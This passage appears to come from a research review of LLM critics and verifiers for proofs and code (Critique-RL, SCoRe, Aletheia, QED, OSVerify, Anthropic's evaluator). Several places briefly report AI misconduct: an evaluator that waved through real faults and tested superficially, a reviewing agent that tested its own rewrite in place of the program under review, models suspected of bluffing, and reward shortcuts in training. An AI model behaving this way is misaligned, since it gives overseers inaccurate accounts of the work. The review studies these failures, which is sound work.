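All these critics had the same number of rounds, so the trained critic's advantage doesn't come from extra calls. GPT-4o fixed slightly more programs than the trained critic in the first round but broke more than twice as many correct ones. The untrained model also reached 11.76% when it could read the test results while writing its critique, but the trained critic did as well without them.

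We can also use these figures to check the recurrence by Yang and colleagues, which predicts later rounds from the first. After five rounds, it predicts 9.3% for the untrained critic, close to the measured 9.21%, but 22.0% for CTRL, well above the measured 16.24%. The easiest repairs probably came first, and any wrong program the critic approves stays wrong because approval ends the loop.

The benefit was smaller on other benchmarks. Five rounds with CTRL raised the score from 30.5% to 33.4% on LiveCodeBench and from 77.8% to 78.7% on a set of basic programming tasks. CTRL also raised the CodeContests score of GPT-4o, a stronger generator, from 20.6% to 25.5% in five rounds. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o scored higher with the untrained Qwen critic (35.5%) than with CTRL (34.1%).

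Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Critique-RL* that rewarding a critic for successful revisions isn't enough. They trained critics for school mathematics with three versions of this reward. Two versions, one that rewarded a right final answer and one that rewarded an improvement over the draft, produced overcautious critics that spoiled fewer right answers but rarely got wrong ones fixed. The third gave 1 for a corrected answer and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. It produced an aggressive critic that got more answers fixed but kept putting right ones at risk. Each critic got better at judging either right or wrong drafts and worse at judging the other kind.

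Critique-RL therefore trains in two stages. The critic first earns rewards only for correct verdicts. In the second stage it earns 1 for a successful revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. The generator had earlier practised following critiques and stayed fixed throughout. These are the results with Qwen2.5-7B in both roles, as percentages:

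| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQUA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 | n/a |
| Trained on example critiques | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| Xie and colleagues' method | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 85.2 |

The average gain over using no critic was 9.0 points. With a smaller 3B model, leaving out the first stage lowered the MATH score by only 1.0 point and leaving out the second lowered it by 2.7, so neither stage explains the gain by itself. Xi and colleagues also found that, on MATH, a vote over several answers that had each gone through critique and revision beat a vote over three times as many plain answers. Both votes used the same number of calls, because each loop takes three, but not necessarily the same number of tokens.

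Neither study tests a generator that receives the same training as the critic and answers alone. In both, the critic practised on thousands of problems by reinforcement learning while the generator's weights stayed the same. Some of the gain could come from the critic getting better at mathematics or programming and putting solutions in its critiques, much as Zhang and Shrestha's stronger reviewers did. Testing the trained generator alone would show how much of the gain depends on having a critic.

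### Training one model to correct itself

An older experiment included that control, though for a single model. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of MATH problems on its first attempt but only 41.4% after a prompt to look for a mistake. Their method, SCoRe, has the model answer, receive a fixed instruction to correct any error, and answer again without a written critique.

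Simpler training methods failed to teach the model to correct itself. When it learned from examples of successful corrections, it mostly learned to leave its answers unchanged. Those examples also contained the original model's mistakes, which differed from the ones it made after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of both attempts but not the improvement from the first to the second. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward without learning to correct itself, by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

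SCoRe makes that shortcut less attractive. In its first stage, the reward depends on the second answer, and a penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

```
bonus = α × (second answer's reward − first answer's reward)
```

Each reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. The model therefore gets a bonus for correcting a wrong answer, a penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and neither for repeating an answer.

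After training, the model solved 60.0% of the problems on its first attempt and 64.4% after correction, a gain of 4.4 points. Before training, correction had lowered its score by 11.2 points. Nearly all of this 15.6-point improvement came from keeping right answers. The share of problems that went from right to wrong on the second attempt fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

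Kumar and colleagues also trained a version of the model only to get its first answer right. It scored 61.8% in one attempt. SCoRe scored 2.6 points higher but needed a second call. With 32 answers per problem, an ordinary vote gained 7.4 points over a single answer, while sampling 16 answers, correcting each once and then voting gained 10.5. Trained self-correction can therefore beat a vote with the same number of answers, which prompted self-critique failed to do in Mirzaei's tests.

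### One set of weights or two

In Critique-RL and the work by Xie and colleagues, the critic had its own weights, while DeepSeekMath-V2 and SCoRe used a single model for everything. These studies don't show which arrangement is better, because they differ in nearly every other way.

Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, trained a single model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write a web page, criticise it and revise it. Their system, WebLoop, rewards the pages according to automatic tests in a browser. The critic reads the code without running it and says which requirements the page meets. Its verdict reward is

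```
accuracy on failed requirements + accuracy on satisfied requirements − 1
```

When a page has requirements of both kinds, a critic that calls everything broken gets a reward of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. After 15 updates, the reward also includes the average improvement over three revisions based on the critique. Training with this schedule led to higher scores on both benchmarks than using either reward alone or mixing them from the start.

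Meng and colleagues also trained versions that left out parts of the loop. The table gives the final scores on two benchmarks of working web pages.

| What the training covered | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, single draft | 30.2 | 23.5 |
| Nothing, full loop | 32.8 | 31.1 |
| Drafts | 36.9 | 23.0 |
| Drafts and revisions, without critiques | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Drafts first, then critiques and revisions | 40.1 | 36.1 |
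| All three together | 41.5 | 38.9 |

Critiques added little on WebRise, where a model trained to revise without them scored within 1.5 points of the full system. On WebGen-Bench, the gap was 12.2 points. Sharing weights between the generator and the critic also seems to have helped the generator. With the same training budget, the jointly trained model's first drafts scored 39.1 and 34.2 on the two benchmarks, compared with 36.9 and 23.0 for the model trained only on drafts.

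Meng and colleagues then paired generators and critics saved at different points in training. The WebRise score was 38.4 when both came from step 20 and 41.5 when both came from step 45. Using a later version of either one raised the score, whichever version of the other it was paired with. The test shows that both roles kept improving together, but because all the saved versions come from the same shared model, it doesn't compare shared weights with separately trained ones.

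*Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. A generator and a critic, both starting from Qwen3-VL, discuss which of two answers people preferred. If both end up identifying the preferred answer, the generator writes an improved answer and the critic compares it with the preferred one. The rewards discourage bad persuasion by giving the critic −2 if it abandons a correct judgement after reading the generator's comments, compared with −1 for an ordinary wrong judgement.

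In an experiment with the 4B version, Zou and colleagues replaced the pair with one model that switched between two prompts:

| | One shared model | Two separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Preference judgements in the generator's role, % correct | 72.5 | 72.7 |
| Preference judgements in the critic's role, % correct | 74.8 | 76.9 |
| Gain in answer quality over the original model, points | 0.42 | 2.43 |

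The shared model judged answers almost as well but hardly got better at writing them, which Zou and colleagues attribute to a lack of specialisation. They add that the shared model's revised critiques were less accurate than its initial ones during training, but the critic in the two-model version had the same problem, so this isn't evidence for using separate models.

The gain in answer quality is better evidence, but it comes from one model size, and the two-model version trained twice as many weights. Zou and colleagues also scored the generator answering alone, without the critic. Separate weights therefore made the training more effective, but this doesn't establish that using a two-agent loop after training gives better answers.

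DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that using one model as both generator and verifier can work at a much larger scale. Its training may have avoided the conflict that Zou and colleagues suspect, because it trained the two roles in turn. In each round, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first, started the generator from the verifier's weights, and then merged both skills into one model for the next round. Checking a proof also requires much of the same knowledge as writing one. But Shao and colleagues didn't compare this model with a permanently separate generator and verifier, which might have done better.

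As a compromise, the generator and critic can share most of their weights. In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) froze a model with 1.5 billion parameters and trained a small set of additional weights for each of three generators and three critics. They reduced the critics' reward in proportion to the generators' average accuracy on the problem, so a critic received the largest reward for being right where the generators had failed. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 39.9% to 41.9%. The best single model made by retraining all the weights from the same starting point reached 44.3%, but it had learned from much more data.

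Training two copies of a model separately doesn't make them independent, because they start with the same knowledge and the same gaps. The benefit that Lu and colleagues measured came instead from verifiers of a different model family.

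## Proof-writing and software systems that use a critic

A developer who wants a finished proof or a working program has little reason to change one thing at a time. Most working systems combine a critic with planning, tools, long prompts and repeated attempts, and their developers report the combined result. These reports are good evidence that a system with a critic can do hard tasks that people care about. They seldom show what the critic contributed, because that would require running the system again without it and asking experts to grade the results. For a new theorem, this can take hundreds of dollars of computing and a lot of a specialist's time.

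### Huang and Yang's pipeline

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have to prove their answers, so a critic has a complete argument to check. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a critique loop for the six problems of 2025 out of prompts alone. One model plays every role, without web search or code:

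1. **Solve.** The model writes a proof. The prompt puts rigour above reaching an answer and tells the model to present partial results if it can't find a full proof.
2. **Self-improve.** The model reviews its draft and continues working on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro can think for at most 32,768 tokens per call and almost always used them all on the first draft, so this step gives it a second allowance.
3. **Report bugs.** A verifier prompt contains the problem and the solution. The model checks every step, quotes each faulty passage and labels the fault a critical error or a justification gap. After a critical error, it skips the steps that depend on it. After a gap, it assumes the claim is true and carries on. The prompt forbids it to repair anything.
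4. **Review the report.** In this optional step, the model deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. **Correct.** The model revises the proof using the report. If it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. The new version goes back to step 3.
6. **Accept or reject.** The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times. It gives up if critical errors or major gaps keep turning up.

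The five checks guard against a verifier that sometimes overlooks an error. If it misses a certain fatal error in 30% of checks, independently each time, the error gets through all five with a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But the same misconception can affect every check by one model, and then the extra checks add little. The rule also makes correct proofs less likely to pass. If the verifier wrongly faults a correct proof 10% of the time, the proof passes five checks in a row only 59% of the time. Huang and Yang didn't measure either rate, but their impression was that the verifier seldom missed critical errors and sometimes complained about gaps that no mathematician would mind.

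The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. For comparison, Huang and Yang cite an evaluation by MathArena, a project that tests models on recent contests. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the best one for human grading. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

Six problems are a small sample, and testing three models doesn't provide eighteen independent results, because every model solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth. Even if the six were a random sample of olympiad problems, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 36% to over 99%.

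The two methods also use different amounts of computation, but the size of the difference is unclear. A proof that passes on the first attempt takes at least seven calls, one to draft it, one to improve it and five to check it. Every failed check adds a report and a correction. Huang and Yang also ran the whole procedure an unstated number of times to get a correct solution, so the total could be well above 32 calls. In their first experiments, Gemini solved Problem 1 only with a hint to use induction, and Problem 2 only with a hint to use analytic geometry. It later solved both without hints, but used more computation.

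Huang and Yang say that the gain with GPT-5 "isolates the contribution of our pipeline". That may be fair for the pipeline as a whole, apart from the difference in cost, but they never ran it without the verifier, so the verifier's own contribution is unclear. They report that the self-improvement step, which mainly gives the model more room to think, already made the drafts noticeably better. The best-of-32 baseline helps a little because it includes a judge, and a model that only picks among finished drafts evidently does much worse than one that also repairs them.

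In a better, independent test, MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after Huang and Yang had released the code. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7%, equivalent to 92nd place. However, the pipeline used more computation than Gemini alone.

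This is still self-critique, but it worked far better than the version Huang and colleagues tested in 2023. The models are much stronger, and the critic examines a complete proof rather than a short calculation. The critic also has a standard for accepting work, whereas Huang and colleagues prompted the model to find problems.

### More judges with the same blind spot

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, took repeated checking much further, using three versions of NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. Like DeepSeekMath-V2, their system keeps a pool of proofs and revises the best ones using written critiques. It starts with 384 proofs per problem. Two of the three versions then each judge every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgments give it the top score. The system officially took part in the 2026 Olympiad and scored 30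 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. The run generated about 2.3 billion tokens.

The official grades are also a rare test of the critics. When the contest ended, the system's own verifiers put its score at roughly 32 points, and so did a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards. The overestimate came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a blind spot that the models share, which more judgments of the same kind wouldn't remove. In their experiments with generators, a second version of the model solved problems that the first couldn't, while doubling the attempts of a single version added little.

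### Aletheia

Olympiad solutions run to a few pages and use school mathematics, and the graders know the answers, whereas a research problem may depend on a large literature, and perhaps only a few people can judge the proof. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, which was built at Google DeepMind for research problems. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser repairs the solution. All three run on Gemini. According to Google DeepMind (2026), a correct solution becomes the final output, while one that needs minor fixes goes to the reviser. If the attempts run out before the verifier approves a solution, Aletheia can report that it has failed.

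Feng and colleagues separated the verifier because they noticed that the model could recognise flaws it had overlooked while writing once it saw its final answer without the thinking that led to it. They guess that training may reward the model for bluffing, or that a long train of thought may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. The second explanation would favour reviewing the answer in a fresh context.

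Feng and colleagues also compared Aletheia with Deep Think, another system built on Gemini, which explores several ideas in parallel and can use more or less computation. Most reports on whole systems lack such a comparison. On 30 olympiad-level problems, with the same base model and no tools, Aletheia scored 93%, higher than Deep Think did at any amount of computation tested. So the gain didn't come simply from using more computation. It may not come from the verifier alone either, because Aletheia's prompts and organisation also differ from Deep Think's. Feng and colleagues also can't control exactly how much computation Aletheia uses.

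In December 2025, they ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. This is what came of them:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that Aletheia returned as potentially correct | 212 |
| Solutions that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
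| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |

The critic saved the mathematicians a lot of reading, since Aletheia returned nothing for 488 problems. But more than two thirds of the gradable solutions it let through were wrong. Of the 13 good ones, nine were for problems that already had solutions in the literature. Of the other four, two were complete solutions and two were partial.

Deep Think later solved eight of these 13 problems with the same base model and about twice the computation. That comparison probably overstates Aletheia's advantage, because the list contains only problems that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think might have solved others that Aletheia couldn't.

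Newer versions did better on FirstProof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran the agent with two different base models, and both runs returned solutions to the same six problems. Experts accepted four of the six from one run and five from the other, though they disagreed about one of those five. Taking the better solution to each problem gives six out of six, but people with relevant expertise chose which solution to prefer.

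Before anyone saw the solutions, another model call with a different prompt reviewed them. It rejected a solution to a seventh problem, which Aletheia would otherwise have submitted. It also classified one of the proofs as fixable and revised it, but the revised proof still contained a fatal error. The extra review therefore caught a flaw that the built-in verifier had missed, but it was not reliable either.

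### QED's 17 accepted proofs

Aletheia's 50 correct answers to the wrong questions show why a critic must check that a proof addresses the stated problem, as well as whether each step follows from the last. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe the same fault in other models, which would strengthen an assumption or prove a special case and present it as the original theorem. Their open-source system therefore first compares the claim with the problem word by word. It then looks up every source the proof cites, because models often invented or misquoted theorems. If the proof passes these and other structural checks, the system checks its logic line by line. The verifier sees the problem and the finished proof but not the reasoning behind it.

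QED also requires the prover to mark the hardest original steps and give them in full detail, because models tended to prove easy steps at length and pass over the hard ones with words like "clearly". For difficult problems, another agent first writes a plan that breaks the proof into parts. If verification fails, a separate agent decides whether to revise the proof, change the plan or start over, because models otherwise tended to drop a good plan at the first obstacle.

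In early versions of QED, one model wrote the proofs and checked them in separate calls, and the checks often missed subtle flaws. An and colleagues attribute this to the model's preference for its own way of reasoning. Yet QED's best-documented result also comes from a single model in both roles. GPT-5.5 wrote 214 candidate proofs for 18 research projects and, as the verifier, accepted 17 of them. Specialists in the relevant fields reviewed and upheld all 17. More thorough checks may be able to make up for not using a different model as the verifier, but An and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches directly.

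All 17 proofs that QED accepted were correct, which is a good record, but the sample is small. If 16% of the proofs that QED accepts were wrong, it would still get 17 correct ones in a row about one time in twenty. QED solved only five of the 18 projects, so some of the accepted proofs probably deal with closely related questions, which makes the effective sample even smaller. There is also no figure for how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct, so the verifier may just have been very strict.

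To see which parts mattered, An and colleagues took two probability problems that QED had solved and removed one component at a time. Without the required citation format, the prover misstated theorems. Without the citation check, one proof relied on unpublished notes. When the prover didn't have to mark the hard steps, it proved the easier of two bounds and only sketched the harder one. Without the planning agents, QED solved neither problem. Ten single attempts by GPT-5.5 Pro, five per problem, also failed. The experiment suggests that planning mattered at least as much as criticism. But it covers only two problems, both chosen because QED had solved them, and it never removed the verifier entirely. There are so few tests partly because of their cost. The five solved projects cost between about $50 and $1,000 each, not including expert review of the proofs.

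### OSVerify checks the critic's objections

Systems that produce more mathematics need stricter critics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a run of Danus, a system Liu helped to build, in which several agents established 3,157 small facts and the final theorem used 499 of them. If the verifier accepts a false fact, every later fact that relies on it is in doubt, and Liu reports that this verifier did occasionally accept errors. But simply making a critic stricter also makes it reject more good proofs.

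Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, state the goal in terms of the human experts who will read whatever the critic lets through. Let p be the share of solutions that are valid, TNR the share of invalid solutions that the critic rejects, and FNR the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. For every valid solution that survives, the experts have to read

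```
1 + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR) / (p × (1 − FNR))
```

solutions on average. The critic should therefore reject as many invalid solutions as it can while keeping FNR below a fixed limit, such as 5%.

Their method, OSVerify, splits criticism into two jobs. A proposer divides the solution into parts, examines each part with the full text at hand, and lists anything that might be wrong. It is meant to over-report. A validator then receives the problem, the solution and one of the objections, and decides whether the error is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the solution. The validator judges each objection 16 times, and OSVerify rejects the solution if the share of "serious" verdicts on any one objection reaches a threshold. Huang and Yang's optional review of the bug report does something similar, and DeepSeekMath-V2 used a meta-verifier for the same purpose in training.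 All three are based on the idea that it's easier to check a specific objection than to find the error.

The table shows the percentage of invalid proofs that the critic rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. Every role used gpt-oss-120b. In the voting method, the model judged the whole proof 16 times.

| Method | Putnam contest problems | Hard2Verify (contest problems) | FirstProof |
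|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38.4 | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| OSVerify | 70.4 | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6 | 83.2 | 62.3 |

If one solution in 20 is valid and exactly 5% of valid proofs are lost, then at the rates for the Putnam problems, experts would read about 13 solutions for every valid one after voting, 7 after OSVerify, and 3 after OSVerify with the trained validator.

This is stronger evidence about criticism than the other system reports offer, because the weights stay the same and Nie and colleagues compared the methods at equal token budgets. On FirstProof, OSVerify rejected more invalid proofs than voting at every budget they tried, and adding more votes on the whole proof soon stopped helping. The gain therefore seems to come from dividing the work rather than from a different model or more computation.

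The test sets are small, though. According to Liu, the FirstProof set has 35 valid proofs, so a 5% limit allows only one false rejection, and the result can depend heavily on one or two proofs. Nie and colleagues also chose each threshold on the same proofs they used to measure the result. They did this for voting too, so the comparison is fair, but a user who must set the threshold in advance may do worse.

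With stronger models, OSVerify found mathematical mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main results held up after revision. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of review by Claude and GPT models had missed the error. Liu adds that OSVerify was running on GPT-5.6 Sol at the time, while the reviewers that missed the error included the newer GPT-6 Astra. The method can therefore matter more than the model. However, the developers selected these successes and don't say how many false objections the mathematicians had to read.

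Even a critic that has to confirm its objections can be too strict. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested an agent that tries to spell out every step of a proof and rejects the proof only after confirming a flaw or repeatedly failing to make progress. On 21 research-level proofs, most of them connected with FirstProof, it rejected all ten invalid ones, while an ordinary check of the whole proof caught eight. But it failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs. One of them assumed without saying so that a certain group was linear, as specialists in that field do, and the agent wouldn't accept the assumption.

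### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

Unlike a critic of proofs, which has to judge an argument by reading it, a critic of software can also use the program. In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of a system that builds complete web applications from a request of one to four sentences. A planner turns the request into a detailed specification, a generator writes the program, and an evaluator tests it.

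In the first version, the generator built one feature at a time. Before writing code, it proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. One feature, a level editor, had 27 criteria to verify. After the generator built the feature, the evaluator opened the running application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and examined the server and the database. It graded the work on several standards, each with a minimum score. If any score fell short, it gave the generator a list of specific bugs to fix.

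The evaluator therefore has external feedback from the running program, and its complaints refer to criteria that both agents accepted beforehand.

The engineer compared the system with a single agent on one task, building a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked fine at first, but its game didn't respond to any input. The full system's game was playable, although a wall that the character couldn't jump over blocked part of the level. The full system cost more than 20 times as much.

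One run of each system is very little evidence, and the engineer who judged the results had built the system and knew which result was which. The critic also wasn't the only addition. The planner expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, so the two systems weren't building the same program. The account doesn't include a test of a single agent with the same specification and 20 times the budget, which might have noticed that its game didn't work.

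Anthropic's evaluator needed several rounds of prompt changes before its grades were reasonable. In early runs, it would find a real problem, reason that it didn't matter, and approve the program. It also tested superficially. In each round, the engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and revised the prompt. Anthropic concludes that making a separate evaluator sceptical is far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. That may be true, but the finished evaluator's prompt also contains the engineer's judgement about what counts as a fault, which the generator never received in the same form.

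In an earlier experiment on web design, the engineer gave both agents the same four criteria for a good design. Even the first drafts, before any criticism, were noticeably better than designs that Claude produced without the criteria. Huang and colleagues had found a similar effect in Self-Refine. Rounds of criticism usually improved the designs, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

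When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the division into features and had the evaluator test the program only after a build was complete. The evaluator was now an unnecessary expense for tasks that the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In a four-hour run that cost $124, the system built a music production program, and the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button didn't record anything. The evaluator was less useful for judging the music, since Claude can't hear.

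There are similar signs in mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 all failed on Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad, even with Huang and Yang's pipeline. Feng and colleagues report that by January 2026 a new version of Deep Think had solved it with simple prompting and a great deal of computation, though the problem had been public for six months by then and the model may have seen it. Liu found that the structure of Danus held back stronger models. Its successor keeps the verifier but gives each agent a larger piece of the problem and no longer consults an outside expert model.

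### Measured results for separate code reviewers

Later studies with larger samples show smaller benefits from code review. *Adversarial Review* (2026) had one model write a program, a separate call review it, and the first model edit it once. On LiveCodeBench, 77% of the programs passed with one reviewer and 75% with two independent reviewers. Both results were within the noise of the model's scores with no review and with Self-Refine. The paper suggests that a single reviewer may approve everything without checking, or raise many small points and miss the real fault.

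*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) tested a more structured review on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repair tasks from open-source projects. GPT-5.5 wrote a repair, then reviewed it using written procedures for checking its assumptions. The instructions forbade it to run tests. The review fixed seven repairs and broke two, raising the number of solved tasks from 380 to 385 out of 470, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the terms of Yang and colleagues' recurrence, the review kept 99.5% of the right answers but fixed only about 8% of the wrong ones. In a smaller comparison on 44 tasks, Claude solved 33 without a review, 33 with the structured review and 32 with an ordinary one.

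Unlike Anthropic's evaluator, none of these reviewers operated the finished program. Permission to run code may not be enough, however. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent judged 143 correct and 157 faulty short programs, which it was free to run. It accepted none of the faulty programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones, compared with an average of 8.8% for six reviewers without tools. A chat model from the same company rejected 16.8% without tools, so the strictness may come partly from the model.

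The logs show that the agent rarely used its tools to test the programs it was reviewing. It ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews and rejected the program in all 171. In 168 of them, it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and then ran only that version. It ran the original program only once.
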